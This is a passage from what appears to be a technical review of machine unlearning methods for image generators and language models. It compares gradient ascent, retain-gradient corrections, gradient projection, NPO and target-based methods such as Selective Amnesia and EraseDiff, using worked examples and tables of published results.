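If the training examples barely overlap, ascent can work well even without a retain term. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* relies on this. The parameters of a linear classifier trained for long enough are approximately a weighted sum of its training examples. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example, so a step of the right size removes its term from the sum. This changes the output on another example only to the extent that the two examples overlap.

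The proof for two-layer networks requires the overlap between examples to be extremely small. With ten examples and 100 neurons, any two examples of length about 1 must have an inner product below 0.0000025. Handwritten digits overlap far more than this, since two of them usually share many inked pixels. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In a test on ten points with 1,000 dimensions, the main danger was a step size far from the right one.

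The first-order formula holds for any smooth loss, including those of VAEs and diffusion models, but most of the other results concern linear models or classifiers. Neither Mavrothalassitis and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested an image generator. Lemma 1 is about accuracy, which a VAE does not have. Its reasoning also applies to a VAE's expected loss, but its bound on the gap relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded values, so the same bound would not follow for an unbounded loss.

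Lemma 1 also covers only random subsets. A classifier retrained without any 1s will get every 1 wrong, however accurate it is on the other digits. Class forgetting is a more favourable case for ascent, because retraining would also greatly raise the classifier's loss on the forgotten class.

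## Using the retained data to limit the damage

A developer who still has some of the retained data can compute a second gradient, g_r, from the average loss on a batch of retained images, and use it to correct each ascent step. The simplest methods alternate between the two gradients, and the most complex penalise the angle between them.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with forget gradient g_f = (3, 4) and retain gradient g_r = (1, 0). Their inner product is 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6. Plain ascent moves the parameters along g_f, so to first order the forget loss rises by 25 and the retain loss by 3 per unit of step size. A positive cosine is realistic, since *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* found one in every setting it measured.

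### Alternating steps and weighted differences

The simplest remedy alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. With θ for the parameters and η for the step size:

θ ← θ + η g_f on even steps

θ ← θ − η g_r on odd steps

In the example, one pair of steps moves the parameters along (2, 4), so the retain loss still rises, but by 2 instead of 3. Mandal and Gottwald tried this method, which they call ascent-descent, on their MNIST VAE. The FID rose from 20.7 to 266.9, compared with 612.3 for plain ascent, but the model still could no longer generate the other digits. They describe ascent-descent as significantly slower at unlearning than plain ascent, but their table lists 0.025 and 0.024 seconds. On CelebA, ascent-descent produced white images, as plain ascent had.

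The retain-minus-forget objective puts both gradients into every step:

θ ← θ − η (g_r − c g_f)

Here c is the weight on the forget loss. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, attributes the popularity of such retain terms partly to convenience, since they add only one term to the loss. In the example, this update moves the parameters along (3c − 1, 4c). The retain loss changes by 3c − 1 and the forget loss by 25c − 3, so the retain loss falls and the forget loss rises only if c is between 0.12 and 0.33. The common choice of c = 1 is outside this range and gives the same direction as ascent-descent.

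For any two gradients with a positive cosine, the safe range is

cos × |g_r| / |g_f| < c < |g_r| / (cos × |g_f|)

where |g| is the length of a gradient. With a cosine of 0.6 the upper limit is 2.8 times the lower one, and with a cosine of 0.9 it is only 1.2 times the lower one. The range also shifts during a run. If the forget gradient grows as the forget loss rises, as it does with squared error, both limits fall, and a weight that was safe at the start becomes too large. And if a network fits its retained data almost perfectly, g_r is close to zero, and so is every safe weight.

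Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, avoid a fixed weight by dividing each gradient by its length. This is equivalent to setting c = |g_r| / |g_f| at every step. That value is the geometric mean of the two limits, so it lies between them unless the gradients are parallel. In the example, c is 0.2 and the parameters move along (−0.4, 0.8), so the retain loss falls by 0.4 and the forget loss rises by 2. The retain loss is guaranteed to fall and the forget loss to rise only when steps are small, so Bu and colleagues also adjust the step size automatically, using an estimate of how sharply the retain loss curves.

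### A smaller step on the forget set

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, control the instability of ascent by giving the forget set a smaller step size, c times the one for the retain set, with c below 1. They also mix some fresh random initial parameters, ξ, into the model at each step:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)ξ − η g_r + cη g_f

With α = 1 there is no noise, and the update is the same as the retain-minus-forget update with weight c. The two updates can differ under Adam. If each loss has its own Adam optimiser, multiplying the forget loss by c doesn't change the update, because Adam cancels constant factors, so the developer must reduce the forget optimiser's step size instead.

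For a strongly convex loss, Tran and Woo prove an upper bound on the retain error. Without noise, the part that depends on c is proportional to (1 + c/2)², so it grows by a factor of 2.25 as c goes from 0 to 1. But this part is well above zero even at c = 0, where the method is ordinary training on the retain set. The bound is therefore too loose to help choose c.

Tran and Woo tested the method on a classifier for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, with a random 30 per cent of the training images as the forget set. The retrained model classified 47.0 per cent of the forgotten images correctly. The figure was 60.9 per cent after training on the retain set alone. The version with small ascent steps and no noise lowered it to 54.7 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the retained images. The ascent steps therefore seem to have helped, but noise without ascent came closer to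 the retrained model, at 50.8 per cent.

### Projecting the forget gradient

Projection, also called gradient surgery, removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient:

ḡ_f = g_f − [(g_r · g_f) / (g_r · g_r)] g_r

θ ← θ + η ḡ_f

In the example, ḡ_f = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The forget loss rises by 16 instead of 25, and to first order the retain loss does not change.

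Bae and colleagues took this technique from multi-task learning, where the gradients of different tasks can conflict. They ran it on the same VAEs as their plain-ascent baseline.

| Forget set | Forget ratio before | Forget ratio after | FID before | FID after | Original training time | Unlearning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 1 (model of 1, 3 and 8) | 0.343 | 0.153 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 219 s | 13 s |
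| CelebA, male faces | 0.394 | 0.150 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 30,000 s | 613 s |

The forget ratio fell by about 55 per cent on MNIST and 62 per cent on CelebA, less than the 65 to 70 per cent stated in the paper. Neither model came close to the target ratio of nearly zero. Unlearning on MNIST took 6 per cent of the original training time, slightly more than the stated maximum of 5 per cent. The MNIST ratio was lower than the 0.264 from plain ascent, but the three plain-ascent runs varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance.

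Their printed update also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the projected forget gradient, which would lower the loss on the forget set, but their stated objective is to maximise that loss. This is probably a misprint, because the number of 1s halved, and further training on the 1s would hardly have caused that.

The theory behind the method has a gap as well. Bae and colleagues start from influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects the loss on another example. The influence is zero when one example's gradient, multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian (the loss's second-derivative matrix), is perpendicular to the other's. They drop the inverse Hessian as negligible, so they require only that the two gradients be perpendicular. But perpendicular gradients can be far from perpendicular once one is multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Projection also changes only the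 step, so the angle between g_f and g_r stays the same until the parameters move.

Even for protecting the retain set, projection is exact only for infinitely small steps. If the retain loss has curvature h along the second parameter in the example, a step along (0, 4) raises it by 8hη². Taking steps a tenth as long over the same distance would cut the total error to about a tenth. This fits the results of Mandal and Gottwald, whose MNIST model collapsed under projected ascent at a step size of 0.001 but not at 0.00001. However, the run with the smaller step size was only ten times as long, so it could also move each parameter only about a tenth as far in total.

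### When to project, and against which gradients

If the inner product g_f · g_r is negative, ascent already lowers the retain loss, and projection discards that benefit. *MAAT* (2026) therefore projects only when the inner product is positive and otherwise uses the full forget gradient.

In the ten-number example, the single parameter should go from 1 to 0. In one dimension, two gradients always point the same way or opposite ways, so unconditional projection removes the whole step and the parameter never moves. Conditional projection lets gradient ascent move the parameter to 0, where the inner product turns positive, and then stops it at most one step past 0.

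*Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) points out that if raising the forget loss and lowering the retain loss require exactly opposite steps, projection leaves no update, so unlearning stops however much of the forget set the model still remembers. Its method therefore projects only when the conflict exceeds a set tolerance, which allows some damage to the retained data.

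The average retain gradient can also hide conflicts with individual images. Suppose g_r = (1, 0) is the average of two retained images' gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The projected step along (0, 4) leaves the average loss unchanged, but it raises one image's loss by 4 and lowers the other's by 4. *Go Beyond Your Means* avoids this by making the forget gradient perpendicular to every retained example's gradient in the batch. No such step exists in this two-parameter example, but many exist in a network with millions of parameters. The method then combines the projected gradient with ordinary descent on the retained batch.

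Projection works least well when the retained data and the forget set are closely related. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) used projection to restore performance on the retained data most similar to the forget set, but found that the usual first-order version could degrade performance significantly.

### Reversing the projection

Mandal and Gottwald swap the roles of the two gradients. Their version of surgery descends on the retain loss after removing the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient:

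ḡ_r = g_r − [(g_r · g_f) / (g_f · g_f)] g_f

θ ← θ − η ḡ_r

In the example, ḡ_r = (1, 0) − 0.12 × (3, 4) = (0.64, −0.48). Descending along ḡ_r moves the parameters by (−0.64, 0.48) per unit of step size. To first order, this lowers the retain loss by 0.64 per unit of step size and leaves the forget loss unchanged.

*Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ko, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both projections. When the two aims conflict, its update ascends along ḡ_f and descends along ḡ_r in the same step.

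| Update | Movement | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the retain set only | (−1, 0) | −1 | −3 |
| Plain ascent | (3, 4) | +3 | +25 |
| Ascent-descent, one pair of steps | (2, 4) | +2 | +22 |
| Retain-minus-forget, c = 0.2 | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | +2 |
| Projected ascent | (0, 4) | 0 | +16 |
| Reversed surgery | (−0.64, 0.48) | −0.64 | 0 |
| Both projections | (−0.64, 4.48) | −0.64 | +16 |

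Reversed surgery is the retain-minus-forget update with c at its lower limit of 0.12, and projected ascent points in the same direction as that update with c at its upper limit of 0.33. Reversed surgery therefore adds a little of the forget gradient, but only enough to cancel the fall in the forget loss that training on the retain set would otherwise cause.

### Penalising the alignment of the gradients

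Surgery works best when the two gradients are already nearly perpendicular, because there is then little to remove. UNO, short for "unlearning via orthogonalization", tries to bring this about. Mandal and Gottwald add the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients to the retain loss:

UNO loss = retain loss + β × cos²

cos = (g_r · g_f) / (|g_r| |g_f|)

The model then takes ordinary descent steps on this combined loss. In the example the cosine is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.36β. Its gradient depends on how g_r and g_f change as the parameters move, which brings in the Hessians H_r and H_f of the two losses:

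θ ← θ − η g_r − 2βη [(g_r · g_f) / (|g_r|² |g_f|²)] (H_r ḡ_f + H_f ḡ_r)

A variant called UNO-S alternates this step with a step of reversed surgery.

Mandal and Gottwald tested these methods on the same VAEs and forget sets they had used for plain ascent, and again measured how long the forget ratio took to fall below 2 per cent.

| Data and method | Time to unlearn | Time per step | Forget ratio after five steps | FID |
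|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original model | – | – | – | 20.7 |
| MNIST, ascent-descent | 0.025 s | 5.1 ms | 0.01 | 266.9 |
| MNIST, reversed surgery | 1.016 s | 7.1 ms | 0.05 | 23.0 |
| MNIST, UNO | 0.055 s | 20.5 ms | 0.00 | 21.8 |
| MNIST, UNO-S | 0.041 s | 15.1 ms | 0.00 | 21.8 |
| CelebA, original model | – | – | – | 166.3 |
| CelebA, reversed surgery | target not reached in 659 steps | 18.3 ms | 0.11 | 176.0 |
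| CelebA, UNO | 0.527 s | 175.7 ms | 0.00 | 174.3 |
| CelebA, UNO-S | 0.283 s | 101.0 ms | 0.00 | 177.1 |

On MNIST, UNO needed about three steps and reversed surgery about 140. Both kept the FID close to the original model's. Reversed surgery also kept the digits intact over 530 steps at a step size of 0.001, a step size that had ruined the model under projected ascent. On CelebA, about 29 per cent of the original model's faces were male, and reversed surgery cut that share to about 4 per cent by the end of the run.

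The CelebA results are weak evidence about how unlearning affects image quality, because the original model, with an FID of 166.3, had little quality to lose. All three methods raised the FID by 8 to 11 points, although Mandal and Gottwald could see no difference in quality. Part of the rise may come from the absence of men in the generated images, if the real images used for comparison included men.

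The samples show side effects that the FID does not isolate. On MNIST, the codes that had produced 1s mostly produced 8s after unlearning, and 3s were the next most common result, so the model generates too many 8s. On CelebA, faces that were already female became more feminine, with broader smiles and more eye make-up. When the forget set was faces with glasses, some faces that had dark glasses before unlearning had dark skin around the eyes afterwards.

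Mandal and Gottwald also added a classifier to the training loss to penalise generated images that belong to the forgotten class. With this addition, reversed surgery took 0.021 seconds on MNIST and 0.181 on CelebA, less than UNO-S took without a classifier. But they seem to have used the same classifier to measure the forget ratio, so the model may partly have learned to change that classifier's output rather than to forget the class.

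UNO penalises a cosine of −0.6 as much as one of 0.6, although a negative cosine would help an ascent step. Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, encourage only the helpful kind of alignment. They take a trial step down the retain loss and then minimise a forgetting objective at the new point. To first order, this favours parameters at which a step that lowers either the retain loss or the forgetting objective also lowers the other.

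On CIFAR-10 classifiers, they compared their method with one that uses explicit projection and another that uses a weighted sum. With a random 10 per cent of the images to forget, the gap from the retrained model, averaged over four measures, was 0.89 points for their method, 1.62 for projection and 2.15 for the weighted sum. With 50 per cent to forget, the weighted sum did best, at 2.18 points compared with 2.62 for their method. The methods differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of alignment.

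### Whether the forget loss has to rise

Reversed surgery and UNO succeed without maximising the forget loss, so their success is not evidence that maximising it works. Reversed surgery holds the forget loss constant to first order, and the UNO loss has no term that rewards a higher forget loss. A UNO step can even lower the forget loss. In the two-parameter example, if both losses have a curvature of 1 in every direction and β = 1, UNO moves the parameters along (−1.15, −0.84). This reduces the cosine, as intended, but it lowers the forget loss by 6.84, more than twice as much as ordinary training on the retain set would.

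Mandal and Gottwald find what they call an ascent step when they analyze UNO for linear regression, starting from a fully trained model, where the retain and forget gradients are exactly opposite. The step ascends along the retain gradient, so at that point it lowers the forget loss. Their analysis also replaces the squared cosine in UNO's penalty with the squared inner product. The squared cosine is at its maximum when the gradients are opposite, so UNO's actual penalty has a gradient of zero at that point and adds no step.

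The 1s probably disappeared because the VAE kept training on the other nine digits, so the codes that had produced 1s came to produce those digits instead. Mandal and Gottwald's map of the codes supports this, since the region for 1s shares its longest border with the region for 8s. UNO was much faster than reversed surgery, so the penalty seems to speed up the change. But Mandal and Gottwald did not test ordinary training on the nine digits from the same starting point, so their results do not show how much either method adds to its effect.

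Ko and colleagues did run that comparison, on diffusion models for CIFAR-10, and their results are better evidence for a forget term. They unlearned each of the ten classes in turn, using 450 retained images, 1 per cent of those available. When the model was trained on the retained images alone, a classifier still recognised the forgotten class in 79 per cent of the images generated for it. The retain-minus-forget objective and the method with both projections each reduced this to zero. The FID was 4.3 for training on the retained images alone, 14.1 for the retain-minus-forget objective and 9.8 for both projections. Longer training without a forget term might have removed more of the class. The methods with a forget term also capped the loss, so the comparison did not test unlimited ascent.

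### The cost in data and computation

Unlike plain ascent, all these methods need retained data, but companies often release models without their training data. *Go Beyond Your Means* gives the example of Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on more than 5 million hours of private recordings. A developer would have to substitute a small public collection such as LibriSpeech for those recordings.

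A small retained set can be enough if it is varied. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Ko and colleagues compared two sets of equal size. One contained only the two classes most similar to the forgotten class, and the other contained equal numbers from every remaining class. With both projections, the FID was 131 with the similar classes and 48 with the balanced set. Leaving out the other seven classes did more harm than including fewer examples of the similar ones.

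A simple projection requires computing and storing one extra gradient per step. Projecting against individual examples requires one gradient per example. For Mandal and Gottwald's CelebA model, which has 8.7 million parameters, 128 such gradients would take about 4.5 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per number. For a model with 675 million parameters, they would take about 345 gigabytes. *Go Beyond Your Means* updates only a small set of added parameters, so each gradient contains fewer numbers.

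UNO uses second derivatives, but it does not have to store a full Hessian, which for the CelebA model would have about 76 trillion entries. Automatic differentiation can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, with an amount of computation proportional to that of running the model once. A UNO step still took about three times as long as a step of reversed surgery on MNIST and almost ten times as long on CelebA, so UNO was faster overall only because it needed so few steps.

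## Capping the loss or replacing it with a target

Training on retained data limits the damage from gradient ascent, but the forget loss still has no maximum, so nothing in the objective stops the ascent. A developer can cap the loss, so that the ascent weakens as the model forgets, or set a target for the model to produce instead, which it learns by ordinary gradient descent.

### A push that fades

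The anomaly detectors whose penalty levels off already capped the loss. In language models, the best-known capped loss is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). Zhang and colleagues derived it from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected. NPO treats every forget example as a rejected answer and uses no preferred answers.

Let u be the log-likelihood of a forget example under the current model minus its log-likelihood under the original model. It starts at 0 and falls as the model forgets. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

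(2/β) log(1 + e^(βu))

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss starts at (2/β) log 2 and approaches zero as u falls, but never goes below zero. Its slope with respect to u is

w = 2e^(βu) / (1 + e^(βu))

The original model is frozen, so u changes only through the current model's log-likelihood. A descent step on the NPO loss is therefore an ascent step on the ordinary loss, with each example's gradient multiplied by its own w.

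| Log-likelihood ratio u | w for β = 0.01 | w for β = 0.1 | w for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.000000004 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

A log ratio of −50 is not extreme for text. An answer of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) reaches it when each token has become about 2.7 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the push on that answer is then about 1.3 per cent of its initial strength.

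As β goes to zero, e^(βu) goes to 1 for any fixed u, so w goes to 1 and NPO becomes plain ascent. The loss minus the constant (2/β) log 2 goes to u, which plain ascent lowers.

Zhao and colleagues show that the same weighting applies to squared error, so one can try it on the ten-number example. With half the squared error as the loss, β = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step takes θ from 1 to 0.1, exactly as in plain ascent, because w starts at 1. After 20 steps θ is about −2.7, compared with −50.5 for plain ascent. But NPO still goes past the retrained value of 0, where w is still 0.56. With β = 1 the run would almost stop after the first step, near the retrained value. β largely determines how far the loss rises, and the developer has to choose it without knowing how far the loss should rise.

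Zhang and colleagues prove how fast this drift grows for logistic regression. They measure how far the classifier's outputs on the forget set, before conversion to probabilities, have moved. Under plain ascent this distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, NPO slows the drift but does not stop it. The proof assumes no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples are nearly perpendicular. It covers only outputs on the forget set, so it does not show how much either method harms performance on the retained data.

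### Forgetting fictitious authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The authors are invented, so a model can learn about them only from this data set. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them.

TOFU reports two scores. Model utility combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although such a value shows only that the test found no clear difference.

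When the task was to forget 1 per cent, some of the older methods passed too, but this is an easy test with only 40 questions about two authors. Plain ascent peaked after six steps. At 5 per cent, only the NPO methods passed. At 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain term both passed and kept most of the model's utility. These comparisons score each method after the pass through the data that gave its highest forget quality, so they assume that training stops at the right time. NPO depends less on that timing, because its forget quality levelled off after several passes instead of collapsing.

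The retain term mattered more as the forget set grew. NPO passed the test for forgetting half of the authors with a retain weight of 5, and for forgetting 90 per cent with a weight of 12. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

### Later findings on NPO

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by some of NPO's inventors, points out that w is close to 1 for nearly every example in the first pass, so NPO begins much like plain ascent and can damage the model before the weights fall. The paper's variant, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and replaces u with the current model's log-likelihood divided by the length of the answer, so the weights differ between examples from the start.

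The table compares the methods on forgetting 5 per cent of TOFU. Its last column shows how much the model's answers about retained authors overlap with the correct ones.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Plain ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain-minus-forget | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
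| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.000000002 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO with a retain term | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

NPO improves on the retain-minus-forget objective almost entirely in forget quality. The utility scores also make the models look better than they are, because overlap on the retained authors fell by about half under NPO.

NPO did worse on news articles from another benchmark, MUSE. Fan and colleagues report that it lowered the model's score for reproducing the articles word for word from 58 to 2.5, far below the retrained model's 21. The model's score on questions about their content fell only from 63 to 57, while the retrained model scored 33. NPO suppressed the wording more than retraining would, but left most of the knowledge in place. SimNPO lowered the score on questions to 45.

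One possible cause is that the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how NPO can shift probability from the forgotten text to paraphrases of it. Fine-tuning can also undo the suppression. After both plain ascent and NPO on TOFU, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recovered forgotten keywords by training on harmless text with similar sentence structure.

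A model can still lose much of its general ability when the loss is bounded. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 58.5 per cent to 49.5 after SimNPO, 43.7 after NPO and 42.6 after the retain-minus-forget objective. The paper attributes NPO's problems partly to an unbounded loss, but this seems to be a mistake, since the NPO loss approaches zero. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model trained with SimNPO also loses much of its utility, even with a retain term, because nothing in the forget loss keeps the model near the original.

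*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared methods on TOFU at equal levels of forgetting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the retrained model was 0.7 to 1.2 for plain ascent and NPO, and about 0.1 for two methods designed to restore the model's earlier behaviour. NPO is clearly more stable than plain ascent, but the evidence that it reproduces retraining comes mostly from one test on one benchmark.

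Researchers have applied NPO to diffusion models, as *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) notes. A diffusion model's likelihood is hard to compute, so these methods compare the model's noise-prediction error with that of a frozen copy of the original. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this comparison to pairs of wanted and unwanted images.

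A VAE is a harder case because changes to its encoder alone can lower the ELBO. If the developer uses the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood, w can fade while the model still generates the digit it was meant to forget, and the cap then ends the run before any forgetting has happened.

### Something definite to produce

NPO does not specify what the model should produce in place of the forgotten data, which *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) counts among its weaknesses. Heng and Soh do specify it. After ascent on the ELBO failed to make their conditional VAE forget the zeros, they chose a substitute distribution q for the label 0 and trained the model to give it a high likelihood. Selective Amnesia, their full method, maximises

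E_q[ELBO(x, forgotten label)] − λ Σ (F_i/2)(θ_i − θ_i*)² + E[ELBO(x, other labels)]

In the first term, x comes from the substitute distribution. For MNIST, x is an image in which every pixel has a random value between 0 and 1. The second and third terms are the parameter penalty and the replay term from the failed attempt. θ_i* is the original value of parameter i, and F_i is the average squared gradient of the ELBO with respect to that parameter. The original model generates both the replayed images and the samples for computing F_i, so the developer doesn't need the original training data.

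Both ELBO terms now go up, so the method no longer depends on lowering a lower bound.

Heng and Soh prove (Theorem 1) that a model that maximises the likelihood of the substitute distribution q has an average log-likelihood on the forgotten class no higher than the original model's. They assume that the original model reproduces the data distribution exactly and that q differs from the distribution of the forgotten class.

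This guarantee is weak because no model can give data a higher average log-likelihood than their true distribution does. If the original model is perfect, any change to it satisfies the inequality. A corollary further assumes that the new model reproduces q exactly, and shows that the drop then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forgotten class's distribution to q. Suppose a class consists of four equally likely images and q spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 images, including those four. The probability of each of the four falls from 1/4 to 1/1,000, so the average log-likelihood falls by log 250, or about 5.5.

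Neither result covers the other two terms of the objective, and no real VAE fits its data exactly, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Heng and Soh made a VAE forget the zeros in MNIST, and made diffusion models forget the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that images generated for the forgotten label belonged to that class.

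| Data | Probability of the forgotten class, before and after | FID of the other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.7% → 5.8% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9% → 15.6% | 9.67 → 9.08 |
| STL-10 | 98.7% → 1.9% | 14.5 → 18.0 |

If the images carried no information about their class, the classifier would ideally give each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the variety of the images went down slightly, so the fall in FID does not mean that unlearning improved the model. Heng and Soh attribute the higher FID on STL-10 to having only 5,000 replayed images.

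Removing the replay term on CIFAR-10 raised the FID to 126 and left the probability of an aeroplane at 73.7 per cent, so replay was necessary for forgetting as well as for quality. Cutting λ from 10 to 1 had a similar but smaller effect, with an FID of 19.3 and a probability of 70 per cent. Using a target removes the term that can grow without limit, but the rest of what the model has learned still needs protection.

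### Noise targets for diffusion models

*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the noise prediction. Its method, EraseDiff, lowers the squared error between the network's prediction on an image to be forgotten and a false target. The target is either the network's prediction for a different class or a fresh draw of uniform noise between 0 and 1.

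The second option amounts to a constant target. A network cannot predict fresh random numbers, so its best prediction under squared error is their average, 0.5 for every component. Once the network predicts that average, the loss stops falling at 1/12 per component, the variance of the noise, and the average gradient is zero.

EraseDiff needs retained images. Each step combines the gradient of the retain loss with a weighted gradient of the false-target loss, and the weight depends on the inner product of the two gradients. The weight is zero if a step on the retained data already lowers the false-target loss enough, and it goes up if the gradients conflict.

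Wu and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, again with aeroplanes as the class to forget.

| Method | Probability of an aeroplane | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97% | 9.63 |
| Training on retained images only | 96% | 8.21 |
| Gradient ascent (NegGrad) | 61% | 76.73 |
| Selective Amnesia | 6% | 8.19 |
| EraseDiff, another class as target | 24% | 8.66 |
| EraseDiff, uniform noise as target | 22% | 7.61 |

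Both targets avoided the collapse in quality that ascent caused. EraseDiff took 12.7 minutes and Selective Amnesia took 140, not counting the time the latter needs to compute its parameter weights. Wu and colleagues also describe their results as better unlearning, but EraseDiff was clearly worse on the probability of the forgotten class. The noise version had a low FID, but its images were also less varied.

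### Whether a retrained model would produce the target

Varshney and Torra (2025), in *Realistic Image-to-Image Machine Unlearning via Decoupling and Knowledge Retention*, object to using noise as the target in models that fill in missing parts of pictures. A model retrained without an image usually wouldn't respond to it with noise. It would fill the gap using colours, edges and textures that it learned from other pictures. *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) includes a simple example of a noise target, a baseline that keeps the training loss but replaces each forget image with Gaussian noise.

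The ten-number example shows that a target biases the result unless it matches what the retrained model would output for the forgotten point. Training on all ten points with the forgotten 10 replaced by a target t gives θ = t/10, which equals the retrained value of 0 only if t = 0. Leghettas and Püschel make the same criticism of EraseDiff, though they grant that a fixed target keeps forgetting bounded.

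Varshney and Torra tested their objection on an autoencoder that fills in the centre of CIFAR-10 images. They marked the images of one class with a row of plus signs, trained the model on them and then tried to unlearn that class. The scores are FIDs against the outputs of a retrained model, so a lower score means a result closer to retraining.

| Method | Forget images | Retained images |
|---|---|---|
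| Plain ascent | 237.7 | 210.1 |
| Pushing codes toward Gaussian noise | 123.6 | 74.2 |
| Training on retained images only | 46.9 | 3.8 |
| Ascent, then training on retained images | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The noise method ended much further from retraining than ordinary training on the retained images. Ascent alone was ruinous, but it was useful as a first stage, perhaps because it erased the plus signs that ordinary training left behind. This advantage did not carry over to individual images. When the forget set was 20 per cent of a class, every method scored between 109.7 and 110.1 on that set, too close to distinguish the methods by this measure.

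Varshney and Torra also replace a questionable target with a requirement that the model's outputs on the forget set differ from the original model's by at least a fixed distance. This requirement is questionable too, because a model retrained without a few ordinary images would hardly differ from the original.

The objection is weaker for a conditional generator that has to forget a whole class. A conditional VAE retrained without zeros has never seen the label 0, so its output for that label depends on accidents of training, and no single output, including noise, is the right one. An unconditional VAE retrained without zeros draws other digits, whereas training it on noise images in place of the zeros would teach it to generate noise some of the time.

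Someone who wants to suppress pictures of a particular person may not care what a retrained model would produce, since any harmless picture will do. Heng and Soh's method, Selective Amnesia, lets the user choose the substitute. They trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to respond to "Brad Pitt" with pictures of ordinary middle-aged men. Among the images with a face, the average probability that a celebrity detector assigned to Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Another method, without a chosen substitute, reached 0.02, but 35 per cent of its images had no detectable face, compared with 6 per cent for Selective Amnesia.

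A poor target can also reveal the deletion. If a model generates static for one label, anyone who tries that label can tell that something was removed. In language models, the usual target is "I don't know", and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to give this answer also gave it to common-sense questions.

### Choosing between them

In image generators, the evidence best supports using a target to suppress a labelled class or a named concept. A plausible substitute, where one exists, is a better target than noise. Developers without the original data can replay samples generated by the model in place of the retain set, if the model still generates the other classes well.

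A cap makes more sense than a target when nobody can specify what the model should produce instead, as with thousands of separate passages in a language model. But it requires a loss that tracks the likelihood of the output, which rules out the usual VAE loss unless the developer also checks the generated images. If the developer has only the forget set, a capped loss is safer than plain ascent, but the first steps are nearly the same, so the developer still needs a small step size and frequent checks.

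If the goal is removal, retained data matter most. Ordinary training on those data moves the model toward the retrained model, but forgetting is slow. ReTrack and BEND, two methods for diffusion models, speed this up by redirecting each forget image toward retained ones. A cap can also work alongside a retain term. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on NPO's retain term from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its utility and came closer to the retrained model on the forget set. At a weight of 5, the match on the forget set got worse.

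## Checking whether the data have been forgotten

A model can pass a test of forgetting because it is so damaged that it fails at everything, or because it still encodes the data but doesn't show them in its outputs. The table lists the usual checks, from the weakest to the strongest evidence of removal, and whether each of these two kinds of model could pass them.

| Check | Could a ruined model pass? | Could a model that still encodes the data pass? |
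|---|---|---|
| High loss on the forget set | yes | yes |
| Low forget ratio and good FID | only if the FID misses the damage | yes |
| Membership inference | yes | yes |
| Slow relearning | yes, unless the tester also measures quality | sometimes |
| Same outputs as retrained models | no | yes |
| Same hidden layers as retrained models | no | only if the data are encoded somewhere the tester didn't look |

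Membership inference ranks above the forget ratio because it can test single images, for which there is no forget ratio. However, it is often less useful than the forget ratio for testing a whole class.

### Loss on the forget set

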